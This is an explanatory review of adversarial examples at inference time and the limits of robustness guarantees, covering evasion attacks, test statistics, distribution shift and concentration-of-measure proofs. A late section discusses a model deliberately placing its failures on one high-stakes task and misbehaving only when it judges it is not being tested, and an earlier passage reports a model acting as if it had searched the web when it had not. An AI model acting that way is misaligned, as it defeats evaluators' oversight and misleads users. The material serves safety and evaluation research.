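# Worst-case inputs at inference time, and whether any robustness guarantee can rule them out

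## What is an inference-time adversarial example, and what would a guarantee against it say?

An adversarial example is an input that someone chooses to make a trained machine-learning model fail. A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs fit a large collection of examples, such as emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. At inference, when the trained model is in use, the parameters stay fixed and the function turns each new input into an output. Researchers call an attack at this stage evasion and distinguish it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data.

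Developers usually test a model on new examples from the same source as the training data and count the errors. A model can make very few errors on this test and still fail on an input that someone found by searching for failures. Many researchers have studied whether it is possible to prove that a given model has no such inputs and, if not, what weaker statement can be proved.

### Distributions, error sets and robust error

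Write $x$ for an input, $f(x)$ for the model's output and $c(x)$ for the correct label. The training distribution $P$ is the source of the training examples, and usually of the test examples too. The deployment distribution $Q$ is the source of the inputs that the model meets in use. Textbook learning theory sets $Q = P$, but in the cases that matter here an adversary may choose $Q$. The error set $E$ contains every input on which the model is wrong, that is, every $x$ with $f(x) \neq c(x)$. For a language model, where no single output is the correct one, $E$ contains the prompts that lead to an unacceptable output. The error rate is the weight that a distribution puts on this set:

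$$\mathrm{err}_P(f) = \Pr_{x \sim P}[x \in E].$$

The set $E$ depends only on $f$ and $c$, so changing the distribution changes how often inputs fall in $E$ but not which inputs $E$ contains.

A threat model states which inputs an attacker may submit, what the attacker knows and how much computation the attacker has. In most of the literature the attacker receives an ordinary input $x$ and may alter it within a perturbation set, typically the ball $B_\varepsilon(x)$ of all $x'$ whose distance from $x$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, point out that the choice of distance already encodes a threat model: the $\ell_\infty$ norm limits the change to any single pixel, while $\ell_0$ limits the number of pixels that change. The robust error is the share of ordinary inputs that have a failure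 within reach:

$$\mathrm{rob}_{P,\varepsilon}(f) = \Pr_{x \sim P}[\text{some } x' \in B_\varepsilon(x) \text{ lies in } E].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the plain error rate.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions of an adversarial example in use by what they compare with $f(x')$, the model's output on the altered input. The error-region definition uses $c(x')$, the correct label of the altered input. The prediction-change definition uses $f(x)$, the model's output on the original input, and the corrupted-instance definition uses $c(x)$, the original input's correct label. Suppose inputs are strings of bits, and both the correct label and the model's output are the first bit. The model never errs, so it has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition. But flipping the first bit of any input changes the output,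 so the altered input is an adversarial example under the other two definitions.

All three definitions agree when the model is right on $x$ and no allowed change alters the correct label, which is plausible for invisible changes to a photograph. Diochnos and colleagues showed that the definitions can differ widely otherwise, and argue for the error-region version as the default. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes a practical drawback of this version, which is that labels for the altered inputs are usually unavailable. Researchers therefore tend to score the model against the original input's label, and the result equals the robust error above only if the alteration did not change the true label.

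### From spam filters to image classifiers

Spammers were evading filters before researchers had a theory of evasion. *"In vivo" spam filtering*, an early account of the problem, notes that spammers have a strong interest in making spam indistinguishable from legitimate mail and eventually find a way around each new filter. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, dates the first research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few changes of wording defeat a linear spam filter. Such a filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. Spammers misspelled words that counted against them and inserted words typical of legitimate mail. In 2005 they moved the message into an attached image, and when defenders began to extract text from images, spammers added noise to the images.

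Non-linear classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, though for some years it seemed that they might not be. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a non-linear detector of malicious PDF files and found that their most aggressive attack succeeded for only 0.025% of the files. Šrndić and Laskov mistakenly attributed this to the detector's non-linearity, but their attack was suited to linear classifiers.

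Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, built an attack that can handle non-linear classifiers. It follows the gradient of the classifier's score, the direction in which the score changes fastest, while keeping the altered file within a maximum distance of the original. A linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can) let almost every malicious file through after the attack added 5 to 10 keywords. A neural network at first seemed much more robust, but only because its score was nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient gave the search no direction. The attack became effective once Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards known legitimate files. Without that term, an attacker with only 100 files on which to train a substitute classifier did nearly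 as well as one who knew the target's parameters. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits this line of work with the first evidence that non-linear malware detectors are vulnerable at test time.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reached a similar result without thinking about attackers. They wanted to understand what image networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that alters a network's output. By Biggio and Roli's account, they expected the object or its background to change visibly. Instead, for every image they tried on every network, they found an alteration that was hard or impossible to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. On a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, alterations of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random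 noise of size 1, which makes the digits barely readable, left accuracy at 51%.

The altered images also caused errors in a network they weren't designed to fool, though the effect was much weaker than on the original target. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the digits and computed adversarial examples against one of them. The other network misclassified 5.9% of these examples. When the researchers enlarged the alterations to 0.1 per pixel, it misclassified 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

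### How many small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples form rare pockets scattered densely through the input space, as the rational numbers lie among the reals. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered something simpler. Take a linear classifier with score

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b,$$

whose label depends on whether the score is positive. Now change every input by $\varepsilon$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every change pushes the score the same way, and if the weights have average size $m$, the score moves by $\varepsilon m n$. The change to each input stays at $\varepsilon$ however many inputs there are, while the effect on the score grows with $n$.

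Suppose a score has 10,000 inputs with weights of $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, and an attacker changes each input by 0.01. In the worst direction, the score moves by $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1.0$. If the sign of each change is random instead, the 10,000 contributions of 0.0001 mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.0001 = 0.01$. The worst direction therefore moves the score a hundred times as far as a typical random direction of the same size. For $n$ weights of equal magnitude, the ratio is $\sqrt{n}$. If the inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the score also has a standard deviation of 1, so the attacker moves the score by a full standard deviation while moving each input by a hundredth of one.

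Random testing will not find this. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, implies that the chance of random signs producing at least a tenth of the worst-case movement is below $10^{-21}$.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a linear model, a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Changing each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99%, though people could still read the digits. They conjectured that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they are too close to linear. As evidence, they offered a fast attack that treats the network as linear around the input. It made one kind of deep network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

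The attack works, but the explanation has held up less well. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at creases, so *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the premise directly by counting the creases between an ordinary input and its adversarial counterpart. It reports that the two lie on different pieces, with significantly more creases along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The linear example proves that high dimension alone is enough to produce adversarial examples in a simple model, but it does not settle why deep networks have them.

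### A small change, or any input at all

All of these image experiments start from an ordinary picture and alter it slightly, and many papers came to treat that as the definition. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected. They count any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles an ordinary one, and they sort attackers by what they may submit:

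- An indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an ordinary input and may make only changes that nobody can detect.
- A content-preserving perturbation: the changes may be obvious as long as the content survives. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally can crop the picture, since the viewers will not mind.
- A non-suspicious input: anything that looks real to a human observer, such as a disguise that gets past both a face-recognition camera and the guards.
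- A content-constrained input: anything that carries a certain payload, like an advertisement in spam or working malicious code in a program.
- An unconstrained input: anything whatever, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face.

Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real-world example of the indistinguishable case, which is the closest to what most defence papers study. The usual example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it, but an attacker could get the same result by knocking the sign over. Distance in pixel space is also a poor measure of what people notice. For example, shifting an image by one pixel is barely visible but counts as a large change under any of the usual norms.

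Gilmer and colleagues supported this with an experiment on a digit classifier that had so far withstood all attacks limited to 0.3 per pixel. The classifier had been trained adversarially, meaning on the worst altered inputs that a search could find. When they allowed changes of any size to background pixels but kept the digit legible, accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model, caused an error after a median of 6 attempts.

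The narrow definition survives partly because it is easy to score. An image close to a labelled one presumably has the same label, so a computer can mark the model's answers, whereas a person has to judge images far from any labelled one. Gilmer and colleagues grant this, and report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant the small-change problem as a toy problem whose solution might generalise. Gluch and colleagues argue that small balls leave out stickers and changes of lighting, but that with no restriction at all no classifier can beat chance, since the attacker could repaint a stop sign as a yield sign. The argument about unrestricted attacks holds only if the right answer remains "stop". Under the error-region definition, the repainted sign is a yield sign, so a model that outputs "yield" is correct. Allowing every input is then coherent but extremely demanding, because it requires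 the error set to be empty.

The wide definition is the natural one for language models, because an attacker can write the whole prompt from scratch and doesn't have to keep it close to an existing one. Gluch and colleagues treat jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what its developers meant it to refuse, as the counterpart of adversarial examples.

A threat model must also specify whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if the attacker's method does not depend on the model, the inputs it produces follow a fixed distribution, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. If the attacker computes inputs from the model's own parameters, the distribution $Q$ changes with each new version of the model, so the defender has no fixed distribution to learn.

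### The three parts of a guarantee

Any guarantee about a model's errors specifies the inputs it covers, the property that holds for them, and the assumptions it depends on. An average-case guarantee bounds how often the model fails on inputs from a stated distribution, while a worst-case guarantee states that the model fails on no input in a stated set.

For the average case, if a model makes 100 errors on 10,000 test examples, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its error rate on $P$ at 2.3%, with 95% confidence. For the worst case, suppose the earlier linear classifier, with 10,000 weights of size 0.01, gives an input $x$ a score of 1.3. Changing each coordinate of $x$ by up to 0.01 moves the score by at most 1.0, so the score stays positive.

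| | Average-case guarantee | Worst-case guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | A fresh input from $P$ | Every $x'$ within 0.01 of this one $x$ in each coordinate |
| Property promised | The model fails with probability at most 2.3% | The model fails on none of them |
| Assumptions | The test examples came independently from $P$; their labels are right; the developers fixed the model before the test; the sample is not among the unlucky 5% | The weights are as stated; the computer evaluates the score accurately; the label is right at $x$ and the same for every $x'$ |

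The average-case guarantee depends on where inputs come from, so it no longer applies if an attacker supplies them from some other $Q$. The worst-case guarantee holds no matter who supplies the input, but only inside one small box around one $x$. Its arithmetic also proves less than the guarantee stated in the table. It shows that the output stays constant, which makes it a simple certificate, but showing that the output is correct also requires the assumptions about labels. For example, a useless classifier that gives every input the same label has a constant output over the entire input space.

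A guarantee can also cover more inputs by requiring a weaker property. Gluch and colleagues describe a guarantee for a model that may decline to answer. Under this guarantee, the model rarely declines ordinary inputs (completeness), and on the attacker's inputs it very likely either answers correctly or declines (soundness).

Robust error, the figure most experiments report, takes the worst case over the changes to each input and then averages over the inputs. This is why Gilmer and colleagues call it "an expectation over the data distribution, not a worst case guarantee". If a model's robust error is 5%, it fails on one ordinary input in twenty, either unchanged or after an allowed change, and an attacker who can choose the starting input will choose one of those.

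## Why does a low error rate not rule out a failing input?

Testing a model on inputs drawn from $P$ estimates the probability that an input from $P$ falls in the error set $E$, but an attacker needs only one input in $E$, however unlikely it is under $P$.

### What a clean test record leaves open

Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ on a random input from $P$. It then passes $N$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^N$. The largest $p$ still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

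$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

A system that passes a million tests without a failure could therefore still have an error rate as high as about 3 in a million. With few tests, the possible error rate is much higher. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which sets out a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false positives among 20 test components. It concludes only that the false positive rate is below 13.9%, and warns against treating the result as proof that the evaluator has no false positives.

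The limit shrinks as $N$ grows but never reaches zero, and for rare failures, making it small enough takes an impractical number of trials. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Its cars must fail less than once in $10^8$ miles, so it would have to drive them at least that far to be reasonably confident that they do (about three times as far for 95% confidence). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) generalizes this point. For any feasible number of independent trials, there is a failure rate below which observing zero harms is not informative evidence of safety. The paper argues that for such rare failures, people should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

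Even the $3/N$ rule requires independent trials from a known source, and published reports of zero failures often don't meet this requirement. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in developers' reports. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Neither number can be used directly as $N$, because a thousand runs of one task provide a lot of evidence about that task but very little about others.

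A model can make no errors on millions of samples and still fail on some inputs. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, describes an experiment that shows this, from *Adversarial Spheres* by Justin Gilmer and others. A network had to tell which of two concentric spheres a point came from, where the spheres had many dimensions and radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, it made no errors in 10 million samples. But its boundary between the two classes was an ellipsoid, and most of the ellipsoid's axes were wrong, either shorter than 1 or longer than 1.3. A point on the inner sphere that lies along an axis shorter than 1 is outside the ellipsoid, so the network assigns it to the outer sphere.

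Ten million samples missed these errors because a random point on a high-dimensional sphere spreads its length over all the axes, and the axes that are too long offset those that are too short. Only a point that lies almost entirely along a few bad axes exposes the mistake. Random sampling almost never produces such a point, but anyone who knows the axes can construct one.

### How search changes the odds

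The arithmetic of testing also gives an attacker's chances. With failure probability $p$ per try, $N$ independent tries produce at least one failure with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN}.$$

For a failure rate of $p = 10^{-6}$ and $N = 10^6$ tries, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. A developer who runs a million tests on such a model has a 37% chance of seeing no failure, and an attacker who then makes a million tries has a 63% chance of finding one. Three million tries raise the attacker's chance to 95%.

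Ordinary use can also find failing inputs that testing missed, because users submit far more inputs than testers do. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. At a failure rate of one in a million, a billion queries contain about a thousand failures, and a test of a thousand queries has a 0.1% chance of containing any. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same limit in their own method, which replays past conversations with a new model before its release. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million, with a chance of under 10%.

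Language models complicate the picture because they choose their outputs partly at random. The same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next, so each prompt $x_i$ has its own failure probability $p_i$. Jones and colleagues write the chance of at least one failure in $n$ queries as

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that harmful outputs from a model that looks safe are in many cases rare, yet common enough to occur at the scale of deployment. An attacker can make them more frequent by finding a prompt that often fails and resubmitting it. Suppose that one prompt in a million fails half the time and the others never fail. The average failure rate is one in two million, but an attacker who finds the bad prompt and keeps resubmitting it needs two tries on average to get a harmful output.

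The highest $p_i$ in a sample therefore matters more to an attacker than the average. Jones and colleagues studied how it grows with sample size, using $Q_p(n)$ for the failure probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. In their data, $-\log Q_p(n)$ shrinks roughly as a power of $n$. For example, suppose the worst prompt in a hundred fails with probability $10^{-6}$ and the worst in a thousand with probability $10^{-3}$. The exponent has halved, and it halves again with each further factor of ten, so the worst prompt in 10,000 fails about 3% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 18%. A test of a thousand prompts would probably show no failure, even though the trend in their failure probabilities already predicts failures in larger samples.

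Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. Forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time. The prompts came from a fixed generator that did not adapt to the model's answers, and the forecasts apply only to further prompts from that generator.

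None of these tries uses what an earlier one revealed. Uesato and colleagues measured how much guidance helps. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand and a simulated car to drive, then looked for starting conditions that led to a fall or a crash. The median humanoid failed once in 110,000 random episodes, so a 95% chance of seeing even one fall required more episodes than the training had used. To guide the search, they trained a second network to predict which starting conditions are dangerous, using records of the agent's earlier versions, which failed more often. They then drew many starting conditions from the usual distribution and ran only the one with the highest predicted risk. This found a fall after a median of 33 episodes, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing needed, and found a crash in 198 times fewer episodes.

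All of these failures lay within the training distribution. Uesato and colleagues state that the method assumes the weaker versions fail in ways related to the final one. A simpler search replayed the starting conditions that had led to failures during training. For the median humanoid, it needed about 10,000 episodes to find a fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For one humanoid and for the simulated cars, it found no failures. An agent can learn to handle the conditions it trained on and still fail on others.

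If failures come in degrees, a search can approach them in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) did this with ten open-weight and two frontier language models, looking for prompts that make a model consume extreme amounts of computation. Each stage keeps the worst cases found so far and samples around them. If one prompt in ten passes each stage, the search can reach one-in-a-million behaviour in six stages without running millions of prompts. Multiplying the stage probabilities gives an estimate of how rare the behaviour is under ordinary prompts, so a tester can also use the search to measure a risk that random sampling would miss.

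### When the inputs no longer come from P

An error rate measured on $P$ does carry over to a different deployment distribution $Q$ if $Q$ isn't too different. Assume covariate shift, meaning that which inputs occur may change but the correct label of each input does not. Assume also that no input is more than $B$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, so that $Q(x) \le B\,P(x)$ for every $x$. Then

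$$\mathrm{err}_Q(f) = \sum_{x\in E} Q(x) \;\le\; \sum_{x\in E} B\,P(x) = B\cdot \mathrm{err}_P(f).$$

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses this step to bound how often a model declines to answer, and the same step bounds how often it makes errors. With an error rate of 3 in a million under $P$ and $B = 1{,}000$, the model fails on at most 0.3% of the inputs from $Q$. $B = 1$ means there is no distribution shift.

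$B$ is hard to know. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) calls a uniform bound on this ratio a stringent condition and also studies a weaker one, a bound on the ratio's average square. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing work assumes either that the ratio is bounded or that it is known exactly. A hospital that starts to see older patients might be able to estimate $B$ from its records, but when an attacker chooses the inputs, $B$ depends on what they submit.

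Suppose an attacker submits only failing inputs, with the same relative frequencies as under $P$. Then $Q(x) = P(x)/\mathrm{err}_P(f)$ on $E$, the smallest valid $B$ is $1/\mathrm{err}_P(f)$, and the bound becomes $\mathrm{err}_Q(f) \le 1$, which is true of every model and so guarantees nothing. Lowering the error rate does not help, because $B$ rises by the same factor. An attacker who repeats a single failing input makes $B$ larger still. If that input were a fifty-word prompt, and each word had a one-in-ten chance of following the words before it, the prompt would have probability $10^{-50}$ and $B$ would be $10^{50}$. Goldwasser and colleagues note that high error rates are unavoidable for a classifier that must always answer, since an adversary can repeat any one error.

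The bound is more useful against a weaker attacker who draws $N$ inputs from $P$, tries them all and submits one that failed, if any did. This attacker can submit $x$ only if $x$ was drawn, which happens with probability at most $N\,P(x)$, so $B$ is at most $N$. The resulting bound, $N\cdot\mathrm{err}_P(f)$, is close to the exact value $1-(1-\mathrm{err}_P(f))^N$ when it is small. With an error rate of one in a million, a thousand blind tries succeed at most 0.1% of the time. A low error rate therefore protects against blind search with few tries. Guided search removes that protection because it can screen thousands of candidates for each one it runs on the model, so limiting the number of tries on the model does not limit $B$.

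Even without an attacker, the move from $P$ to $Q$ can make an estimate inaccurate. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations of one misbehaviour, in which GPT-5.4 used a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. After release, they measured 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and little to changes in what users asked. Most of their forecasts were much closer, but they describe all of them as conditional on the traffic they sampled.

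### Two rules that fit the same data

So far we have assumed that every input has a settled correct label, and the problem has been that errors are rare under $P$ and common under $Q$. A second problem is that the training data may not determine the correct label.

Suppose a learner must decide whether a number lies inside some unknown interval, and $P$ produces only the numbers 1, 3, 5 and 8. The labels are "outside" for 1 and 8 and "inside" for 3 and 5. The true interval might be $[3, 5]$ or $[3, 7]$. Both intervals give the same labels to all four numbers, so the learner cannot distinguish between them using any number of examples from $P$. But 6 is outside the first interval and inside the second, so whichever label the learner gives it is wrong for one of them.

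In the general argument, two rules $c_0$ and $c_1$ agree wherever $P$ has weight and give opposite labels on some other region $U$. The data are the same under either rule, so the learner produces the same $f$, or the same distribution over $f$ if it uses randomness. If $Q$ puts all its weight on $U$, the expected error rates under $c_0$ and $c_1$ add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The argument does not depend on how the learner works, so a better algorithm cannot avoid this.

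The same problem can arise when $P$ gives the region $U$ a positive weight $u$. A training set of $n$ examples contains nothing from $U$ with probability $(1-u)^n$, which is about 90% for $u = 10^{-6}$ and $n = 100{,}000$. In those cases, the learner has no more information about $U$ than if $u$ were zero. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19 because the training data had none.

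Many results on covariate shift exclude the zero-weight case by assuming that $Q$ produces only inputs that $P$ can also produce. Under that assumption, unlimited data would identify the true rule, but $Q$ could still concentrate on an error that is rare under $P$.

### What the replies have to assume

The two-labelling argument shows that no learner is right under every rule. But only one rule is true, and a learner might well be right under that one, because real rules are not arbitrary. What counts as a bird does not change at random from one photograph to the next.

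This helps only if the true rule belongs to a family so narrow that the training data determine the rule everywhere $Q$ might go, and the learner uses that fact. The example above fails even though intervals are about as simple as a family gets. For the two spheres, a narrow enough family exists: rules that compare a point's distance from the centre with a threshold. The network was not restricted to that family, so most of its axes were still wrong after a million examples.

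People disagree about whether everyday categories have this kind of structure. One commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argued that many do not, because tiny changes to a business plan can decide whether the business succeeds, so the boundary between good and bad plans may be as intricate as a fractal. Another replied that some function from plans to profits still exists, and that failing to learn it is a limitation of the tools. Neither had data, and even if such a function exists, it may not be learnable from the available examples.

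A different reply is that learning algorithms have useful biases, since they don't choose at random among the rules that fit. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, agrees that these biases determine what a model does on new kinds of input, because infinitely many functions can match the training data and diverge elsewhere. But the reply holds only if the biases favor functions that agree with the true rule outside $P$. Tests on $P$ cannot confirm that, because every function in question passes them.

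*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and others, who altered pictures of one class until a network classified them as another, then trained a new network on the altered pictures with the mistaken labels. To a person, the training data looked like birds labelled as bicycles, yet the new network did well on ordinary, unaltered pictures. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that people do not notice but that predict the class under $P$. A rule based on such patterns and a rule based on visible shapes can agree on ordinary photographs and disagree on altered ones, which is the two-labelling situation in practice.

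A model's biases can also improve. One commenter on the essay cites a very large vision model that relied on shape over texture in 87% of decisions, compared with 96% for people, and attributes this to the model's size. Another commenter suspects that deliberate design changes were responsible. The first commenter acknowledges that adversarial examples still exist for such models.

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers who work on keeping advanced AI under control, disagreed about how much can be achieved with better biases. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the standard training method, to leave "weird squiggles" in the learned function that a powerful intelligence could find, and did not think more computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that a network with enough capacity and data, trained on adversarial examples, would probably withstand adversarial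 perturbations. Christiano was speaking of altered versions of natural images, whose labels are known, whereas Yudkowsky had in mind anything a powerful search could find, so their predictions were not quite opposites. The essay leans towards Christiano, but its evidence is about altered images and bears only weakly on Yudkowsky's wider claim.

Finally, attackers have limited resources, they may not know the model's parameters, and an operator can block an account after too many attempts. This reply assumes a bound on $B$, and whether that bound holds depends on the threat model. A cap on attempts does little if the attacker can search on a copy of the model, or on a substitute that fails on some of the same inputs. Some of the altered digits in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments transferred between models in this way.

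An AI system may run the search itself, without an attacker. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* considers a system that uses a learned function to score how good actions look and searches an enormous number of options for the highest score. The function may be right virtually all of the time on natural inputs, but the search favours options that the function scores too highly. The system's own computing power then limits $N$, and its developers usually want to increase that power.

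### When the model chooses where to fail

The 2025 research agenda of UK AISI's alignment team aims for proofs that a training process, given enough data, time and model capacity, will produce a system with a desired property, such as honesty. The team expects these proofs usually to guarantee a success rate of $1-\varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$, and says it is still far from having them. Standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed according to the data. In the team's view, the worst case for safety is that a sufficiently advanced model could control these failures strategically. This is a harder case than the one most of this literature considers, in which somebody else exploits the model's mistakes.

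Suppose a system carries out 10,000 equally common tasks and fails at one, an error rate of 0.01%. One of the tasks, perhaps a change to the system's own security settings, would do enormous damage if it went wrong. If the failure falls at random, the chance that it hits this task is 1 in 10,000. A model that deliberately fails at only this task has the same error rate, because an error rate counts every failure equally. The inputs have not shifted, so the density-ratio bound holds with $B = 1$, but it gives no protection because the model chose which task to fail. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment research has to bound how likely and how large the worst outcomes are, since a good average can conceal rare but severe failures.

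Such a model would do better still by failing only outside tests, which requires telling tests from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as evaluation or ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional evaluations as evaluations, and only 5.4% of real conversations. This is not evidence that the model uses the ability to misbehave, but a model with that ability could in principle confine its errors to inputs outside the tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* adds that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, that strategy shapes everything the evaluators see, so combining many kinds of test cannot reveal more than the strategy allows.

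Simulated deployments narrow the gap between testing and deployment, since GPT-5.2 classified them as evaluations about as rarely as it did real conversations. But the $3/N$ limit still applies. UK AISI lists it as an open problem whether anything can restrict what a system can do in the remaining $\varepsilon$ of cases.

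## Must there be failing inputs close to ordinary ones?

A classifier's failing inputs can be so rare that testing never finds one, yet still lie close to almost every ordinary input. This is common in high-dimensional spaces, an effect called concentration of measure. In 2018 several groups used it to prove that, for certain distributions, most ordinary inputs have a failing input nearby, whatever the model or training method. These proofs are the main mathematical case for calling adversarial examples unavoidable. Because they apply to every classifier, doubts about them concern their assumptions about the inputs and their definition of failure.

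### Rare and close at once

Suppose an input's $n$ coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. A typical input then has length about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, because its squared length is the sum of $n$ squares that average $\sigma^2$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ coordinates, so the typical length is about $388\sigma$.

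Now suppose the model fails exactly when the first coordinate exceeds $3.09\sigma$, which happens for 0.1% of inputs. Half of all inputs have a positive first coordinate, and an attacker can make the model fail on any of these by raising that coordinate by at most $3.09\sigma$, or 0.8% of the typical input's length. This percentage is small because the typical length grows with $n$, while the spread along any single direction stays at $\sigma$.

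Moving the errors elsewhere would not help. Among all sets of a given probability, the one with the fewest inputs nearby is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Write $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$, and $E_\varepsilon$ for all inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of the error set $E$. Then

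$$\Pr[x \in E_\varepsilon] \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\Pr[x \in E]) + \varepsilon/\sigma\right).$$

The left side is the robust error. With an error rate of 0.1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.001) = -3.09$, so $\varepsilon = 3.09\sigma$ gives a robust error of at least 50%. Doubling the distance to $6.18\sigma$, still only 1.6% of the typical length, gives a robust error of at least 99.9%.

Reducing the error rate moves the errors away very slowly:

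| Error rate | Distance that brings at least half of all inputs within reach of a failure | Share of typical length, for $n = 150{,}528$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.33\sigma$ | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | $3.09\sigma$ | 0.8% |
| 1 in a million | $4.75\sigma$ | 1.2% |
| 1 in a billion | $6.00\sigma$ | 1.5% |
| 1 in $10^{20}$ | $9.26\sigma$ | 2.4% |

For this distance to reach 10% of the typical length, the error rate would have to be about $10^{-329}$. No test could confirm an error rate that low, and a model would in practice have to be perfect to achieve it.

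### The two spheres again

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a later version of *Adversarial Spheres*, looked for this effect in networks trained on the two concentric spheres described earlier, in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, one ordinary network with two hidden layers made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere. A gradient search still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

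The search stayed on the sphere, so every failing input was one that $P$ could have produced, with its correct label unchanged. Adversarial examples for this dataset therefore exist within the data distribution, although some researchers had suggested that they lie only outside it.

Among error sets of a given size on a sphere, a round cap has the fewest points near it. Gilmer and colleagues used this to show that, for an error rate $\mu$, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$. In $n = 500$ dimensions, this is 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and 0.21 at one in a million. They trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data, and whenever they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to this maximum. The networks could therefore become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

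On this problem, a network could eliminate its errors. The network with an ellipsoidal boundary had most of its axes wrong after a million training examples, but in the 50-million-point setup it reached a perfect solution with no adversarial examples. The theorem assumes an error rate above zero, so it did not apply to that solution.

### Other distributions

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the result from spheres to any concentrated distribution. Let $\alpha(b)$ be the largest share of inputs that can lie further than $b$ from a set containing at least half of all inputs. A distribution is concentrated if $\alpha(b)$ falls quickly as $b$ grows. The paper proves that if the error rate exceeds $\alpha(b)$, more than half of all inputs lie within $b$ of an error.

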